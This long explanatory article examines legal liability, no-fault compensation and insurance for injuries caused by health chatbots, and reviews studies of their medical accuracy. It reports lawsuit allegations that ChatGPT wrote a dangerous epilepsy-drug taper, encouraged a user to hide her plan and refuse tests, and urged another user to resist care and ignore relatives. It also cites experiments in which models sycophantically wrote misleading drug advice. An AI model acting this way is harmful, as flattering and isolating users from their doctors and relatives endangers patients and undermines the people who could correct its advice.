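Many people have no doctor to ask. About 27 million people in the US had no health insurance in 2024, and OpenAI has reported that seven in ten health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside normal clinic hours. Etkin and Joralemon accept that such patients aren't wrong to ask a chatbot, but consider it an open question what accountability should follow when the answer is bad. Cordovano's campaign is also about access, and a patient can want access without agreeing to excuse the company that provides it.

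### When the law treats a risk as accepted

Congress has explicitly limited liability to expand access to treatment at least once. The Right to Try Act of 2018 lets people with life-threatening illnesses take drugs that the FDA hasn't approved, and largely shields the makers and doctors from lawsuits, though not for gross negligence. But the patient must have run out of approved treatments, a doctor must certify this, and the patient must consent in writing. People who ask a chatbot for health advice don't go through any similar process.

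Without such a statute, a company can argue that the injured person knowingly accepted the danger, a defence called assumption of risk. In *Knight v. Jewett* (1992), a woman lost a finger after a rough game of touch football, and California's Supreme Court held that the player who hurt her had no duty to remove risks inherent in the game. The court added that a defendant must not increase those risks. OpenAI could argue that occasional errors are inherent in chatbots, but this defence looks weak if Wan's parents can prove that flattery and engagement features made ChatGPT's errors more persuasive.

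California courts usually treat unreasonably taking a known risk as comparative fault, which reduces a person's damages in proportion to her share of the blame. This reduction applies in strict product liability as well as negligence, and in a death case it lowers what the family receives. Other states are harsher, and the table shows what a defendant would owe in a negligence suit over a $1 million loss if nobody else was at fault.

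| Rule | Patient 30% at fault | Patient 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
| Pure comparative fault (California, Washington) | $700,000 | $400,000 |
| Comparative fault with a cut-off above 50% (Florida) | $700,000 | Nothing |
| Contributory negligence (Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina, Virginia) | Nothing | Nothing |

Which state's law governs a case therefore matters a great deal. Scott Winters lives in Florida, and if a court applied Florida law and found him mostly to blame for his injury, he could recover no damages. A California statute in force since January 2026 stops AI companies from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously, but they can still dispute causation and argue that other people were at fault.

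A jury might assign Wan very little of the fault if it thought she was reasonable to trust ChatGPT, or most of it if it thought no sensible engineer would trust a chatbot with an epilepsy drug. She hid the plan and refused a blood test, which would count against her. But ChatGPT allegedly encouraged her to do both, and courts don't normally blame a patient for following her doctor's bad advice.

### What a user can sign away

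Under OpenAI's terms of use, users agree to rely on its output at their "sole risk". The terms also cap the company's liability at $100 or a year's payments, whichever is greater. OpenAI cited its terms when it answered the Raine family's lawsuit in November 2025.

California courts often enforce liability releases for gyms and ski slopes, but in *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963) the court refused to enforce one that a patient had signed to get into a university hospital, giving up his right to sue for negligence. The judges reasoned that people need hospitals and can't bargain with them. A chatbot falls somewhere between a gym and a hospital. The argument about access works against the companies here, because the more people rely on ChatGPT for lack of a doctor, the more it resembles the hospital in *Tunkl*.

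In California, a release cannot bar a claim for gross negligence, which means an extreme departure from ordinary care. The state's Supreme Court ruled this in 2007, in the case of a 14-year-old girl with epilepsy who drowned at a city swimming camp after her mother signed a release. A release signed by a parent can still bar a claim for ordinary negligence. A child's own agreement is much weaker, because a minor can usually cancel a contract before turning 18 or within a reasonable time afterwards. Sam Nelson was 16 or 17 when he started using ChatGPT, but he kept using it as an adult, which a court might treat as acceptance of the terms.

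Etkin and Joralemon note that in *Garcia*, a case concerning a 14-year-old, Character Technologies' disclaimers did not prevent the judge from treating its app as a product. English law explicitly bars businesses from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by their negligence, and under the Consumer Rights Act 2015, agreeing to such a term doesn't by itself count as accepting the risk. An English court can still reduce damages if the victim was careless, and the EU's new product liability directive permits the same.

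### OpenAI's rule on medical advice

OpenAI has also written the patient's freedom to choose into the Model Spec, its published document on how ChatGPT and its other models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which introduced an edition in February 2025, endorsed letting people explore ideas "without arbitrary restrictions". The October edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), lists wrong medication doses among the mistakes a model might make. One of its remedies is to give users the information they need to decide for themselves.

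Under the rule on medicine, the model should inform people "without providing definitive advice that would be best given by a licensed professional", and should add a short disclaimer or point the user to qualified help. In OpenAI's example, a user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. A good reply explains the likely causes and when to see a doctor. Replying "You have orthostatic hypotension" breaks the rule, though the diagnosis may well be right. OpenAI doesn't want bare refusals either. In a parallel example about buying shares, a reply that declines to advise and offers only generalities is a violation.

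Wan's taper schedule clearly violated that standard. Her parents argue that OpenAI should have put advice about medicines under a firmer rule. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) distinguishes hard rules, which users and outside businesses cannot override, from defaults, which at least some of them can. For example, ChatGPT should refuse to help build a bomb however the user asks, but it should drop its default politeness for someone who wants to be roasted. OpenAI reserves hard rules mostly for things like catastrophic risks, direct physical harm and breaking the law, and its rule on medical advice is a default.

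In the October 2025 text, only a business that builds its own app on the model can override this rule, though some press accounts describe it as a default that users can override. The confusion may come from a neighbouring rule against recommending medication in conversations about mental health, which users can override with an explicit request.

So the Spec did not allow Wan to override the rule, and GPT-4o more likely failed to follow it. OpenAI concedes that its models don't fully match the Spec, partly because training lags behind the text and can't cover every situation. GPT-4o was already 17 months old when the October edition came out.

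That weakens the parents' argument somewhat, because a firmer rule would have changed who could switch it off, and nobody seems to have done so. The Spec already had a hard rule that ChatGPT should support users' ties to the people around them, and if those people include their doctors, GPT-4o broke that rule too. Still, OpenAI presumably trains and tests hardest for the rules it ranks highest, and helping someone stop taking a drug that prevents dangerous seizures fits OpenAI's own category of direct physical harm.

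OpenAI may have made the rule a default so that, for example, a hospital's app could discuss exact doses with pharmacists. But it could allow that and still make the rule a hard one in the consumer app, because the Spec lets OpenAI set different hard rules for different products.

Sam Nelson's parents attack the principle of autonomy more directly. PPC Land (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to answer his questions about recreational drugs in April 2024, a month before GPT-4o launched. In their complaint, his parents blame its later answers on a revised Spec that required the model to inform users without influencing them and to avoid sounding preachy. That approach is sensible for a question about tax policy, but much less so when a teenager who has taken one sedative asks about adding another.

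### What the companies say their products are for

In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies banned using its tools for tailored medical advice "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". *OpenAI Updates Usage Policies*, an alert from the law firm Baker Donelson, interprets the change as an attempt to limit liability and notes that the software would continue to answer such questions. A user who asks for a personal schedule for tapering a medication with no doctor involved therefore breaks OpenAI's policy, even though ChatGPT may write the schedule.

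OpenAI, which launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, describes it as a way "to support, not replace, medical care". Its rivals describe their products in similar terms. Anthropic let users connect health records to its Claude chatbot that same month, and presents this as help with understanding test results and preparing for appointments. Amazon's Health AI, first offered to members of the company's One Medical clinics, can also book a visit with a clinician there, which makes advice to see a doctor much easier to follow.

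Nelson's parents want a court to suspend ChatGPT Health until independent experts certify it as safe. According to their complaint, OpenAI has said that more than 40 million people a day consult ChatGPT about health. A company with that many users can hardly rely on a statement of purpose if it knows people use the product for something else.

### What a patient has to know

A choice counts as consent only if the person understands the risk, and California applies this to refusing care as well as accepting it. Rena Truman repeatedly declined a Pap smear, a test for cervical cancer, and died of the disease at 30. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), the state's Supreme Court held that a doctor must explain the risks of declining such a test. Truman was free to refuse, but her doctor could be liable for not telling her the risks.

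Wan knew more than Truman did, from long experience of epilepsy and from ChatGPT's early advice to consult a doctor. She seems to have accepted some risk of more seizures when she began. It is much harder to say that she still accepted that risk after the warning signs appeared, because ChatGPT's replies attributed them to something else, which could have misled her about whether she had had a seizure.

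Winters' lawyers describe something similar. According to FindLaw, they allege that ChatGPT urged him to resist medical care. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* adds that it allegedly encouraged him to ignore friends and relatives who wanted him to get help. If so, the chatbot was undermining the people most likely to correct its advice.

ChatGPT may also lose its early warnings in a long conversation. OpenAI acknowledges in the Spec that when a conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT cuts some of it, prioritizing keeping the newest and most relevant parts, and that the user may not know. Nelson's parents include this in their complaints about GPT-4o's design. A user may remember a warning from weeks ago and assume that ChatGPT is still taking it into account after it has been cut.

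A general notice that ChatGPT makes mistakes also doesn't help people identify which answers to doubt. Nelson, for example, believed that ChatGPT "had to be right" since it could draw on the whole internet, as he once explained to his mother, and experiments suggest that many people overrate its medical answers. Etkin and Joralemon describe a test in which researchers asked ChatGPT whether a patient could take the Covid drug Paxlovid with verapamil, a blood-pressure medicine. It reported no interaction, though the combination can lower blood pressure dangerously. A patient who asked that question would have been as careful as anyone could expect and still not have known the risk.

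OpenAI already accepts that some users need more protection from their own choices. Its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) announced separate principles for users aged 13 to 17. A rule based on age won't protect an adult going through a run of seizures, though she may be no better able to judge a chatbot's answer than a healthy 17-year-old.

### What a refusal costs

Suppose an uninsured man with epilepsy finds on a Friday night that he has ten lamotrigine tablets left. If a chatbot refuses to discuss his medicine, he may take his usual dose until the tablets run out and then stop abruptly, which is the most dangerous way to come off the drug. A useful reply would warn him against stopping abruptly and tell him that pharmacists in many states can dispense an emergency supply, and that community health centres charge according to income.

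If none of that worked, tapering off with the last tablets might be safer than taking full doses until they ran out. He could then benefit from the kind of schedule that was wrong for Wan. The chatbot could tell the two cases apart by asking whether the user has a doctor, whether the drug is working and why he wants to stop. But it would have to rely on the answers, and someone as determined as Wan might learn which ones produce a schedule.

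This is a good reason to be wary of the broadest remedies in the lawsuits. Nelson's parents want ChatGPT to refuse all requests about illicit drugs and to end the conversation automatically during a medical crisis. Someone whose friend has stopped breathing after taking kratom and Xanax needs to be told at once to call an ambulance, and may need help with what to do until it comes. Under OpenAI's Spec, the model should never quit a mental health conversation, and that seems the better approach to an overdose as well.

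## Compensation without proof of fault, and how each rule changes behaviour

Anyone who sues over a chatbot's advice has to argue, often for years, about who was careless or what was wrong with the product. No-fault compensation avoids that argument because a fund or an insurer pays injured people without proof that anyone was at fault. The payments are usually smaller than a jury's award, but more people get them, and sooner. However, a company that is no longer liable for injuries may do less to prevent them.

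### Why better software could leave patients worse off in court

In *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021) imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department. Her hospital has told her to use software to diagnose chest pain, and she believes it diagnoses better than the average heart specialist. For one patient, the software puts the chance of a particular condition at 76%. The symptoms roughly fit, so she starts treatment for that condition. But the patient has a much rarer condition, for which the treatment is dangerous.

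A claim against this doctor could easily fail, because a careful doctor might well have done the same. As software improves, fewer patients should be hurt, but those who are will find it harder to show that a doctor should have known better. Holm and colleagues think this strengthens the old case for no-fault compensation in medicine.

They doubt that suing the developer would fill the gap. Strict product liability could work where the software fails a recognisable group, such as people with darker skin whose cancers it misses, but it works less well for scattered errors. Two systems that each detect 97 cancers in 100 will probably miss different patients, so a patient can't prove that one system is defective just by showing that the other would have caught her cancer. The EU's new directive has since classed software as a product, which removes another of their objections but doesn't resolve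 this difficulty in proving a defect.

A no-fault fund would compensate any patient whose outcome was both unexpected and harmful. Holm and colleagues suggest that the state, developers or both could pay into it. The fund could also take over the patient's right to sue and recover money from a developer whose design had failed. They acknowledge that such schemes tend to cost more overall and may weaken deterrence, and that deciding what counts as unexpected reintroduces a question close to causation. This last difficulty is a serious one, because people with chest pain sometimes die even when their treatment is perfect.

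### How existing schemes work

| Scheme | Who pays | What the injured person must show | Main exclusions |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, since 1974 | Earners through a levy, and taxpayers for people without earnings | Treatment caused an injury that is not an ordinary consequence of it | Harm due mainly to the underlying illness |
| Nordic countries, from 1975 | Health care providers, most of them public | Care probably caused the injury, and an experienced specialist would have avoided it or equipment failed | Most unavoidable complications |
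| US vaccine programme, since 1988 | Vaccine buyers, through a tax of 75 cents a dose for each disease | A listed injury within a set time, or proof that the vaccine caused it | Unlisted vaccines and most injuries lasting six months or less |

New Zealanders can't sue for ordinary damages over an injury that the scheme covers. From 1992 to 2005, they had to show medical error to be compensated for a medical injury. Holm and colleagues report that the 2005 reforms improved access to compensation but raised its cost. They also say that claimants need not show a causal link, but the statute still requires that treatment caused the injury. Its definition of treatment includes diagnosis and the failure of tools used in care, so it would easily cover a hospital's AI.

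Swedish patients can still go to court, but most have little reason to. The specialist test is easier for them to satisfy than negligence because it compares their care with what an expert would have done, rather than an ordinary competent doctor. The patient with chest pain might still not qualify under this test if a specialist would have made the same mistake. She would then have to rely on the equipment rule, and officials would have to decide whether software that is right 97% of the time has "failed" when it is wrong.

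*Gaps in the Global Regulatory Frameworks for the Use of Artificial Intelligence* offers the US vaccine injury compensation programme as a model for AI errors. An injured person must apply to the programme before suing a manufacturer. If the injury is on the official list and began within the listed time, the programme presumes that the vaccine caused it. The programme pays at most $250,000 for a death. Someone who rejects the award can still sue, although the Supreme Court held in 2011 that the programme's statute blocks claims about a vaccine's design.

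### Could such a scheme cover direct advice?

Holm and colleagues exclude AI that patients use themselves from their argument, and existing schemes mostly exclude it too. New Zealand's scheme covers treatment by a registered health professional or at one's direction. ChatGPT is not a registered health professional, so if Wan had lived in New Zealand, the scheme would probably not have covered her death, leaving her parents free to sue.

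Legislators could easily change that definition. The harder problem is that a hospital knows whom it has treated and for what, whereas ChatGPT gets health questions from millions of strangers. Many of them are already ill, and some will get worse within days whatever the chatbot writes. A fund that paid whenever a bad outcome followed a conversation would amount to general insurance against illness. It's hard to see why AI companies should pay for such insurance, though it may be worth having.

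A list like the one for vaccines would narrow the claims. For example, the fund could presume causation if a chatbot wrote a schedule for stopping an anti-seizure drug without establishing that stopping was sensible, and the user had a seizure or died within 30 days of following it. The saved conversation would show the advice. Wan's parents would qualify, and so would the family of someone whose epilepsy would have been fatal anyway. The fund would accept some payments of the second kind so that it could settle claims quickly. But officials can list only dangers they know about, so the list would have left out the man who replaced his table salt with sodium bromide.

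Families would also learn less from a fund than from a lawsuit. Pre-trial discovery could reveal what OpenAI knew about GPT-4o's behaviour in long conversations, but officials running a fund would have little reason to investigate this because they wouldn't have to decide fault. A US scheme that let families claim compensation and still sue would avoid this problem, although companies would then question paying for a fund that didn't protect them from lawsuits.

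### What insurers cover

Insurance could also pay people quickly, but many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, explains that ordinary business policies used to cover AI losses because they didn't mention AI. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which drafts the forms that most US general liability insurers build on, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI.

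*Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three AI exclusions. One removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage and harms such as defamation from a company's whole general liability policy. Another removes coverage for bodily injury and property damage only from the part that covers products and completed work. The third does not exclude bodily injury. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, told Jergler that more insurers are filing with state regulators to use these exclusions. A small company that adds someone else's chatbot to its pill-reminder app could therefore discover, after a user is poisoned, that its general policy won't pay.

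Insurers are cautious because they lack reliable data on AI losses and fear that the losses could be enormous, according to EconoFact's *Can Companies Insure Against AI’s Growing Risks?* (2026). Lyons adds that a single AI fault can produce thousands of identical claims at once. Chatbots carry this risk because a bad update reaches every user within days, whereas a careless doctor injures patients one at a time.

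John Doyle, who runs the insurance broker Marsh, described "very limited claim activity to date" and warned that broad exclusions would cause confusion, according to *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026). Injuries may be more common than the number of claims suggests.

Some insurers do want this business, as Doctronic's malpractice policy shows. *Digital health AI adoption is outpacing the policies covering it* (Rosanes, 2026) reports on a survey of 600 digital health executives by the insurer Beazley. The share of companies buying a single policy for several kinds of risk rose from 40% in 2024 to 53% in 2026. One injury involving AI can lead to claims under medical, technology, cyber and general liability policies, and separate policies leave gaps between them. Beazley sells digital health insurance, so it benefits if executives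 worry about those gaps.

The largest developers may be unable to get enough insurance. In October 2025 Carrier Management (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, though another person familiar with the policy said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would pay for only 150 injuries at $2 million each. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits. Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. In its October 2026 filing to go public, Anthropic warned that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic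 IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). That warning concerns disasters much larger than one patient's death. An insurer could easily cover a single death, but thousands of deaths from the same fault would be much harder to cover.

Governments could make insurance compulsory, as they do for drivers. In 2020 the European Parliament asked for a law that would make operators of high-risk AI strictly liable and require them to insure, capping their liability at €2 million for deaths and injuries from one incident. The European Commission never proposed it, and its abandoned AI Liability Directive provided only for a later review of the need for insurance. Britain, however, passed a law for self-driving cars in 2018, under which the car's insurer pays the injured person first and then recovers the money from whoever was responsible.

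Compulsory insurance for health chatbots would protect patients if a small company went bankrupt, and an insurer might demand safety tests before selling a policy. But if no insurer will sell a policy at a price the company can afford, the requirement effectively bans its chatbot.

### A worked example

Suppose a service answers 10 million questions about medicines a year and causes 40 serious injuries, each costing $2 million, for a total of $80 million. The figures in this example are invented. A safeguard costing $30 million a year would cut the injuries to 10, preventing $60 million of harm, so society would gain $30 million.

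The table shows what the company would spend each year, including the cost of the safeguard. For negligence, we assume that a court would find the company careless without the safeguard and careful with it, so the company would owe nothing for the remaining 10 injuries if it used the safeguard.

| Rule | Without the safeguard | With the safeguard | Does the company adopt it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, every victim can prove causation | $80 million | $50 million | Yes |
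| Negligence, every victim can prove causation | $80 million | $30 million | Yes |
| Strict liability, one victim in five can | $16 million | $34 million | No |
| Negligence, one victim in five can | $16 million | $30 million | No |

If only one victim in five can prove causation, the safeguard saves the company $12 million in damages under strict liability, or $16 million under negligence, so the company won't spend $30 million on it. Here the share of victims who can prove their case determines whether the company adds the safeguard, and the choice between strict liability and negligence, which takes up so much of the legal argument, makes no difference. The real share may be much lower. Harvard researchers who reviewed New York hospital records from 1984 estimated that fewer than 2% of patients injured by negligence even filed a claim.

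Now suppose that the safeguard also makes the service withhold 400,000 useful answers, each worth $100 to the person who asked. That adds $40 million to the safeguard's cost, so society gives up $70 million to prevent $60 million of harm, a net loss of $10 million. A company that is fully liable under a strict rule still adopts it, because it spends $30 million to avoid $60 million in damages and the people it turns away can't sue for the lost answers. It would hesitate only if turning them away cost it a lot of revenue. A court applying negligence could count the lost answers and decide that a careful company would leave the safeguard out, but only if it considered people who aren't part of the case.

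Strict liability can also lead a company to close a worthwhile service. Suppose the company uses the original safeguard, which blocks no useful answers, and earns $4 an answer, or $40 million a year. Under strict liability it would have to spend $50 million on the safeguard and damages, so it would shut down even if its answers were worth $1 billion to users. Under negligence it would spend $30 million and stay open.

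The effect of a no-fault fund depends on how it raises its money. Suppose ten such companies each cause 40 injuries, and the fund pays every victim, for a total of $800 million. Under a flat levy, each company pays $80 million. If one company adopts the $30 million safeguard, the fund saves $60 million, but that company's levy falls by only $6 million. It therefore declines to adopt the safeguard, as do the other nine, although each would be $30 million better off if they all adopted it. If the fund instead charges each company $2 million for each injury its service causes, a company that adopts the safeguard keeps the whole $60 million saving.

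Charging by record still requires officials to trace injuries to particular companies, but they can correct for the injuries they miss more easily than a court can. If they trace one in five, they can charge $10 million for each of those, and the safeguard again saves the company $60 million. A court normally awards the plaintiff's loss and can award more only as punitive damages, which require much worse conduct than ordinary carelessness.

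The United States pays for vaccine injuries with a flat tax on vaccines, and New Zealand pays for treatment injuries with money from workers and taxpayers, regardless of their doctors' records. An AI compensation fund modelled on either would leave companies with little financial reason to fix a dangerous chatbot. Letting the fund sue developers, as Holm and colleagues suggest, would restore part of that incentive.

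### What happened when the rules changed

The example assumes that companies calculate their expected costs and act on them. *Liability for harm caused by AI in healthcare* also assumes that fault-based liability deters carelessness, but the evidence that it does so for doctors is rather weak. In 2020 Michelle Mello of Stanford and three colleagues reviewed 37 studies of malpractice risk and the quality of care, most of which found no connection between the two.

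Insurance may be one reason. A US doctor's premium usually depends far more on specialty and location than on the doctor's own record, so it works much like a flat levy. Hospitals bear more of their own losses, and the economists Zenon Zabinski and Bernard Black found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after several states capped malpractice damages in the 2000s. This suggests that liability has some effect on safety.

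Liability may also change care without making it safer. *Artificial intelligence in healthcare* argues, without data, that fear of lawsuits pushes doctors towards standard care and away from AI recommendations, which sometimes harms patients. The economists Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber provide good evidence for the broader point. They studied US military hospitals in years when service members treated there could not sue for malpractice but their families could. They found that hospital spending was about 5% lower on patients who couldn't sue, and detected no harm to those patients.

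In 1994 Congress barred most lawsuits against manufacturers of small aircraft over planes more than 18 years old. Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok found that planes became less likely to crash once they passed that age, apparently because owners and pilots took more care when they could no longer sue the manufacturer. Some chatbot users might also take more care if they could not sue. But Wan could not check an explanation of her symptoms the way a pilot can inspect a plane.

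The best evidence for a levy based on each company's record comes from workplace accidents. US employers pay for injured workers' compensation without proof of fault, and larger employers' premiums rise with their own claims. Michael Moore and Kip Viscusi estimated in 1989 that deaths at work would have been over 20% higher without this system. A chatbot fund would find it harder to keep such good records, because employers know who works for them and usually where an accident happened. No-fault car insurance seems to have done worse. Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found that state laws limiting drivers' liability were associated with more road deaths, although other researchers found no such effect.

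Lawsuits have reduced supply in some markets. In 1984 two of the three companies distributing the combined diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough vaccine in the US stopped, and federal officials warned doctors of a shortage. The price had risen steeply, and the economist Richard Manning later attributed most of the increase to liability. Congress created the vaccine programme two years after the shortage.

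App companies that rely on someone else's model could lose access to it if the developer fears being sued, as happened with materials for medical implants. After jaw implants failed around 1990, patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a few cents' worth of Teflon for each one. DuPont and other suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo found that patents for new implants fell sharply, until Congress protected suppliers in 1998. A developer that earns a fraction of a cent from each answer in another company's epilepsy app could also decide that the revenue doesn't justify the legal risk, and forbid medical uses altogether.

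But less liability doesn't always mean more invention. In another study, Galasso and Luo found that patents for medical devices fell after states capped malpractice damages. Doctors had less to fear from lawsuits, so they were presumably less eager to buy equipment that would help them avoid one.

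## Whether harm comes from the AI's answers or from how people use them

Lawsuits, and levies based on the injuries each company causes, work only if someone can decide which injuries a company's chatbot caused. AI companies can argue that the chatbot often isn't the cause, because people leave out symptoms, misread sensible replies or do what they had already decided to do. If that is what usually goes wrong, more accurate answers would prevent few injuries, but if the answers are usually at fault, even careful users are in danger. Researchers have tested both explanations, though mostly on models the companies have since replaced.

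### Good answers that users didn't get

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment run from Oxford with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which a person at home must choose among five options, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each scenario. Participants worked through up to two scenarios, and for each they chose an option and named the conditions they had in mind.

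Three groups had to consult a chatbot running OpenAI's GPT-4o (the model Wan used), Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, all released in spring 2024. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly an internet search or their own knowledge. The researchers also gave the scenarios to the models with no participant involved.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
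| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model names one while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant names one afterwards | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% | Under 34.5% |
| Model alone chooses the right level of care | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chooses the right level of care | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% | Under 44.2% |

The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, but had 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

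Correct diagnoses were lost at two points. GPT-4o named a relevant condition in about 95% of responses when it had the whole scenario, but in only about 66% of conversations with a person. Participants then left about half of those conditions out of what they wrote down at the end.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out relevant information, and the user mentioned more symptoms later in only 7 of those. A doctor would have asked for the missing details. The chatbots also named about two conditions per conversation, only a third of which were relevant, and the users' final lists were hardly more accurate. Users seem to have struggled to recognize good advice rather than ignored it, and recognizing it is hard without medical training.

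So user error doesn't clear the developer of responsibility. California holds manufacturers responsible for misuse they could reasonably foresee, and a company with hundreds of millions of users can surely foresee that some will forget to mention a symptom.

The models were much weaker on urgency. Even with the full scenario, they chose the right level of care in only 56% of responses on average. ArentFox Schiff concludes from this experiment that real-world error comes largely from users who omit symptoms and chatbots that don't ask about them. That fits the results for diagnosis, but much of the error about urgency occurred even when no user was involved. The advice could also vary for no good reason. Two participants described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

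The participants were acting out a script, and someone with a real headache knows more about it and has more reason to keep asking. OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026) also reports that OpenAI objected, apparently to this experiment, that it used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company has since dealt with some of the problems. The objection is fair for today's ChatGPT, but not for the GPT-4o that Scott Winters and Wan used.

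### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health missed

In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) at Mount Sinai in New York tested ChatGPT Health without human users. They used the version available soon after its launch in January 2026. They wrote two versions of 30 scenarios, one with symptoms only and one that added examination findings or test results. They then varied the patient's race and sex, obstacles such as lack of insurance, and whether a friend or relative had played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health had to choose one of four levels of care, from monitoring at home to going to the emergency department.

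In clear emergencies, 33 of the AI's 64 responses (51.6%) advised less urgent care than the condition required, an error called undertriage. These responses told patients to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours.

Lawyers and journalists have widely quoted the 51.6% figure, but all 64 responses behind it came from two scenarios. ChatGPT Health undertriaged a severe asthma attack in 28 of 32 responses, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, in 5 of 32. Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested a stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta, and found no undertriage in 128 responses. Across all six emergencies, the rate is 17%. The 51.6% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, though the results are good evidence that it handled one kind of asthma attack badly.

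The AI's error in the asthma case is worrying. It noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign that he wasn't breathing enough, but dismissed this because he could still speak in full sentences. Wan was similarly reassured when she reported losing stretches of time. A patient who provides the right test result and is told it isn't alarming has not misused the AI.

In borderline cases, where doctors would accept either of two levels of care, reassurance from friends or relatives raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%. This is a smaller effect than the published odds ratio of 11.7 suggests. Only 21 of the 40 changes were towards less urgent care, and nearly all of the answers that changed after reassurance stayed within the range doctors would accept. The researchers found no significant effect in clear cases.

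ChatGPT Health is also supposed to show a banner with a crisis line number when someone may be suicidal. For a 27-year-old man who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when he described only his symptoms. When the researchers added normal blood results, it appeared in none. Across 14 versions of scenarios about suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only four, and it appeared more reliably for a patient with no method in mind than for patients who had one. As the developer, OpenAI bears the clearest responsibility here, because the user had plainly described suicidal thoughts and the company had already built the safeguard.

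OpenAI told OPB that the Mount Sinai test did not represent how people use ChatGPT. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that making the software pick one level prevented it from giving conditional advice, such as going to hospital if the wheezing gets worse. They argue that real patients would supply less information, so the software would probably perform no better for them. That is plausible, but a real patient who felt worse an hour later might also write again and get a different answer.

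### Unsafe answers about treatment

Neither experiment covered decisions about whether to take, change or stop a medicine. In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) came closer by asking four chatbots 222 ordinary questions, such as how to treat a baby's high fever, between September and December 2024. Physicians who didn't know which chatbot had written each answer judged whether it met the standard of a board-certified specialist. They called an answer unsafe if acting on any part of it could hurt the patient.

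Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with 21.6% of its answers below the standard and 5% unsafe. Llama 3.1 did worst, with 43.2% below the standard, and both it and GPT-4o gave unsafe answers about 13% of the time. Only one physician judged each answer, so the study doesn't measure how often another would have disagreed. The physicians also marked an answer down when the chatbot should have asked a question first, which supports the view that missing information is partly the software's fault.

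The research on drug questions is older and has serious limits. Etkin and Joralemon cite a study by Sara Grossman and colleagues in which nearly three-quarters of ChatGPT's answers were incomplete or wrong, and some of its references didn't exist. The researchers asked the free 2023 version of ChatGPT only 39 questions, which had come to a pharmacy college's information service. Etkin and Joralemon also cite Wahram Andrikyan and colleagues, who asked Microsoft's Bing chatbot about the 50 drugs most often prescribed in the US, also in 2023. Experts reviewed only 20 of the answers and judged that 22% of these could cause severe harm or death. The researchers had picked those 20 because they looked inaccurate, incomplete or risky, so the rate among all the answers must have been much lower.

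Bad answers do more damage when people can't recognise them. In an experiment by Shruthi Shekar and colleagues, 300 people without medical training read answers by doctors and by GPT-3, a model from 2020. Physicians had sorted the AI answers into accurate and inaccurate. The participants trusted the inaccurate AI answers about as much as the doctors' answers, and many said they would follow them. That weakens the argument that Wan should have known better, though she had lived with epilepsy for 17 years and the participants had no such experience of the illnesses they read about. It also suggests that doctors will miss some bad AI advice if patients mention only what seemed odd to them.

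Sycophancy makes this worse, because a user's mistaken belief can lead a model to confirm it. Shan Chen and colleagues told five models from 2023 and 2024 that a drug had new side effects, and asked them to write a note advising people to take another product, which was the same drug under a different name. The GPT models could match the two names but wrote the note every time. When told that they could refuse and should first recall what they knew about the drugs, GPT-4o and GPT-4 refused and gave the right reason in 94% of cases. The experiment involved no patients, and writing a misleading note is a different task from advising someone who is frightened. But the large effect of a two-sentence instruction is useful evidence for a plaintiff who has to show that a safer design was feasible.

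### What newer models have shown

More recent models do better. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, published in November 2026, compared three chatbots on patients' questions about breathing problems. ChatGPT-5.5 undertriaged in 4 of its 50 high-risk responses, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. ChatGPT-5.5's 8% rate would still be alarming in an emergency department. It is far below the earlier 51.6%, but the two studies used different cases and scoring, so the gap doesn't measure how much ChatGPT improved over the year.

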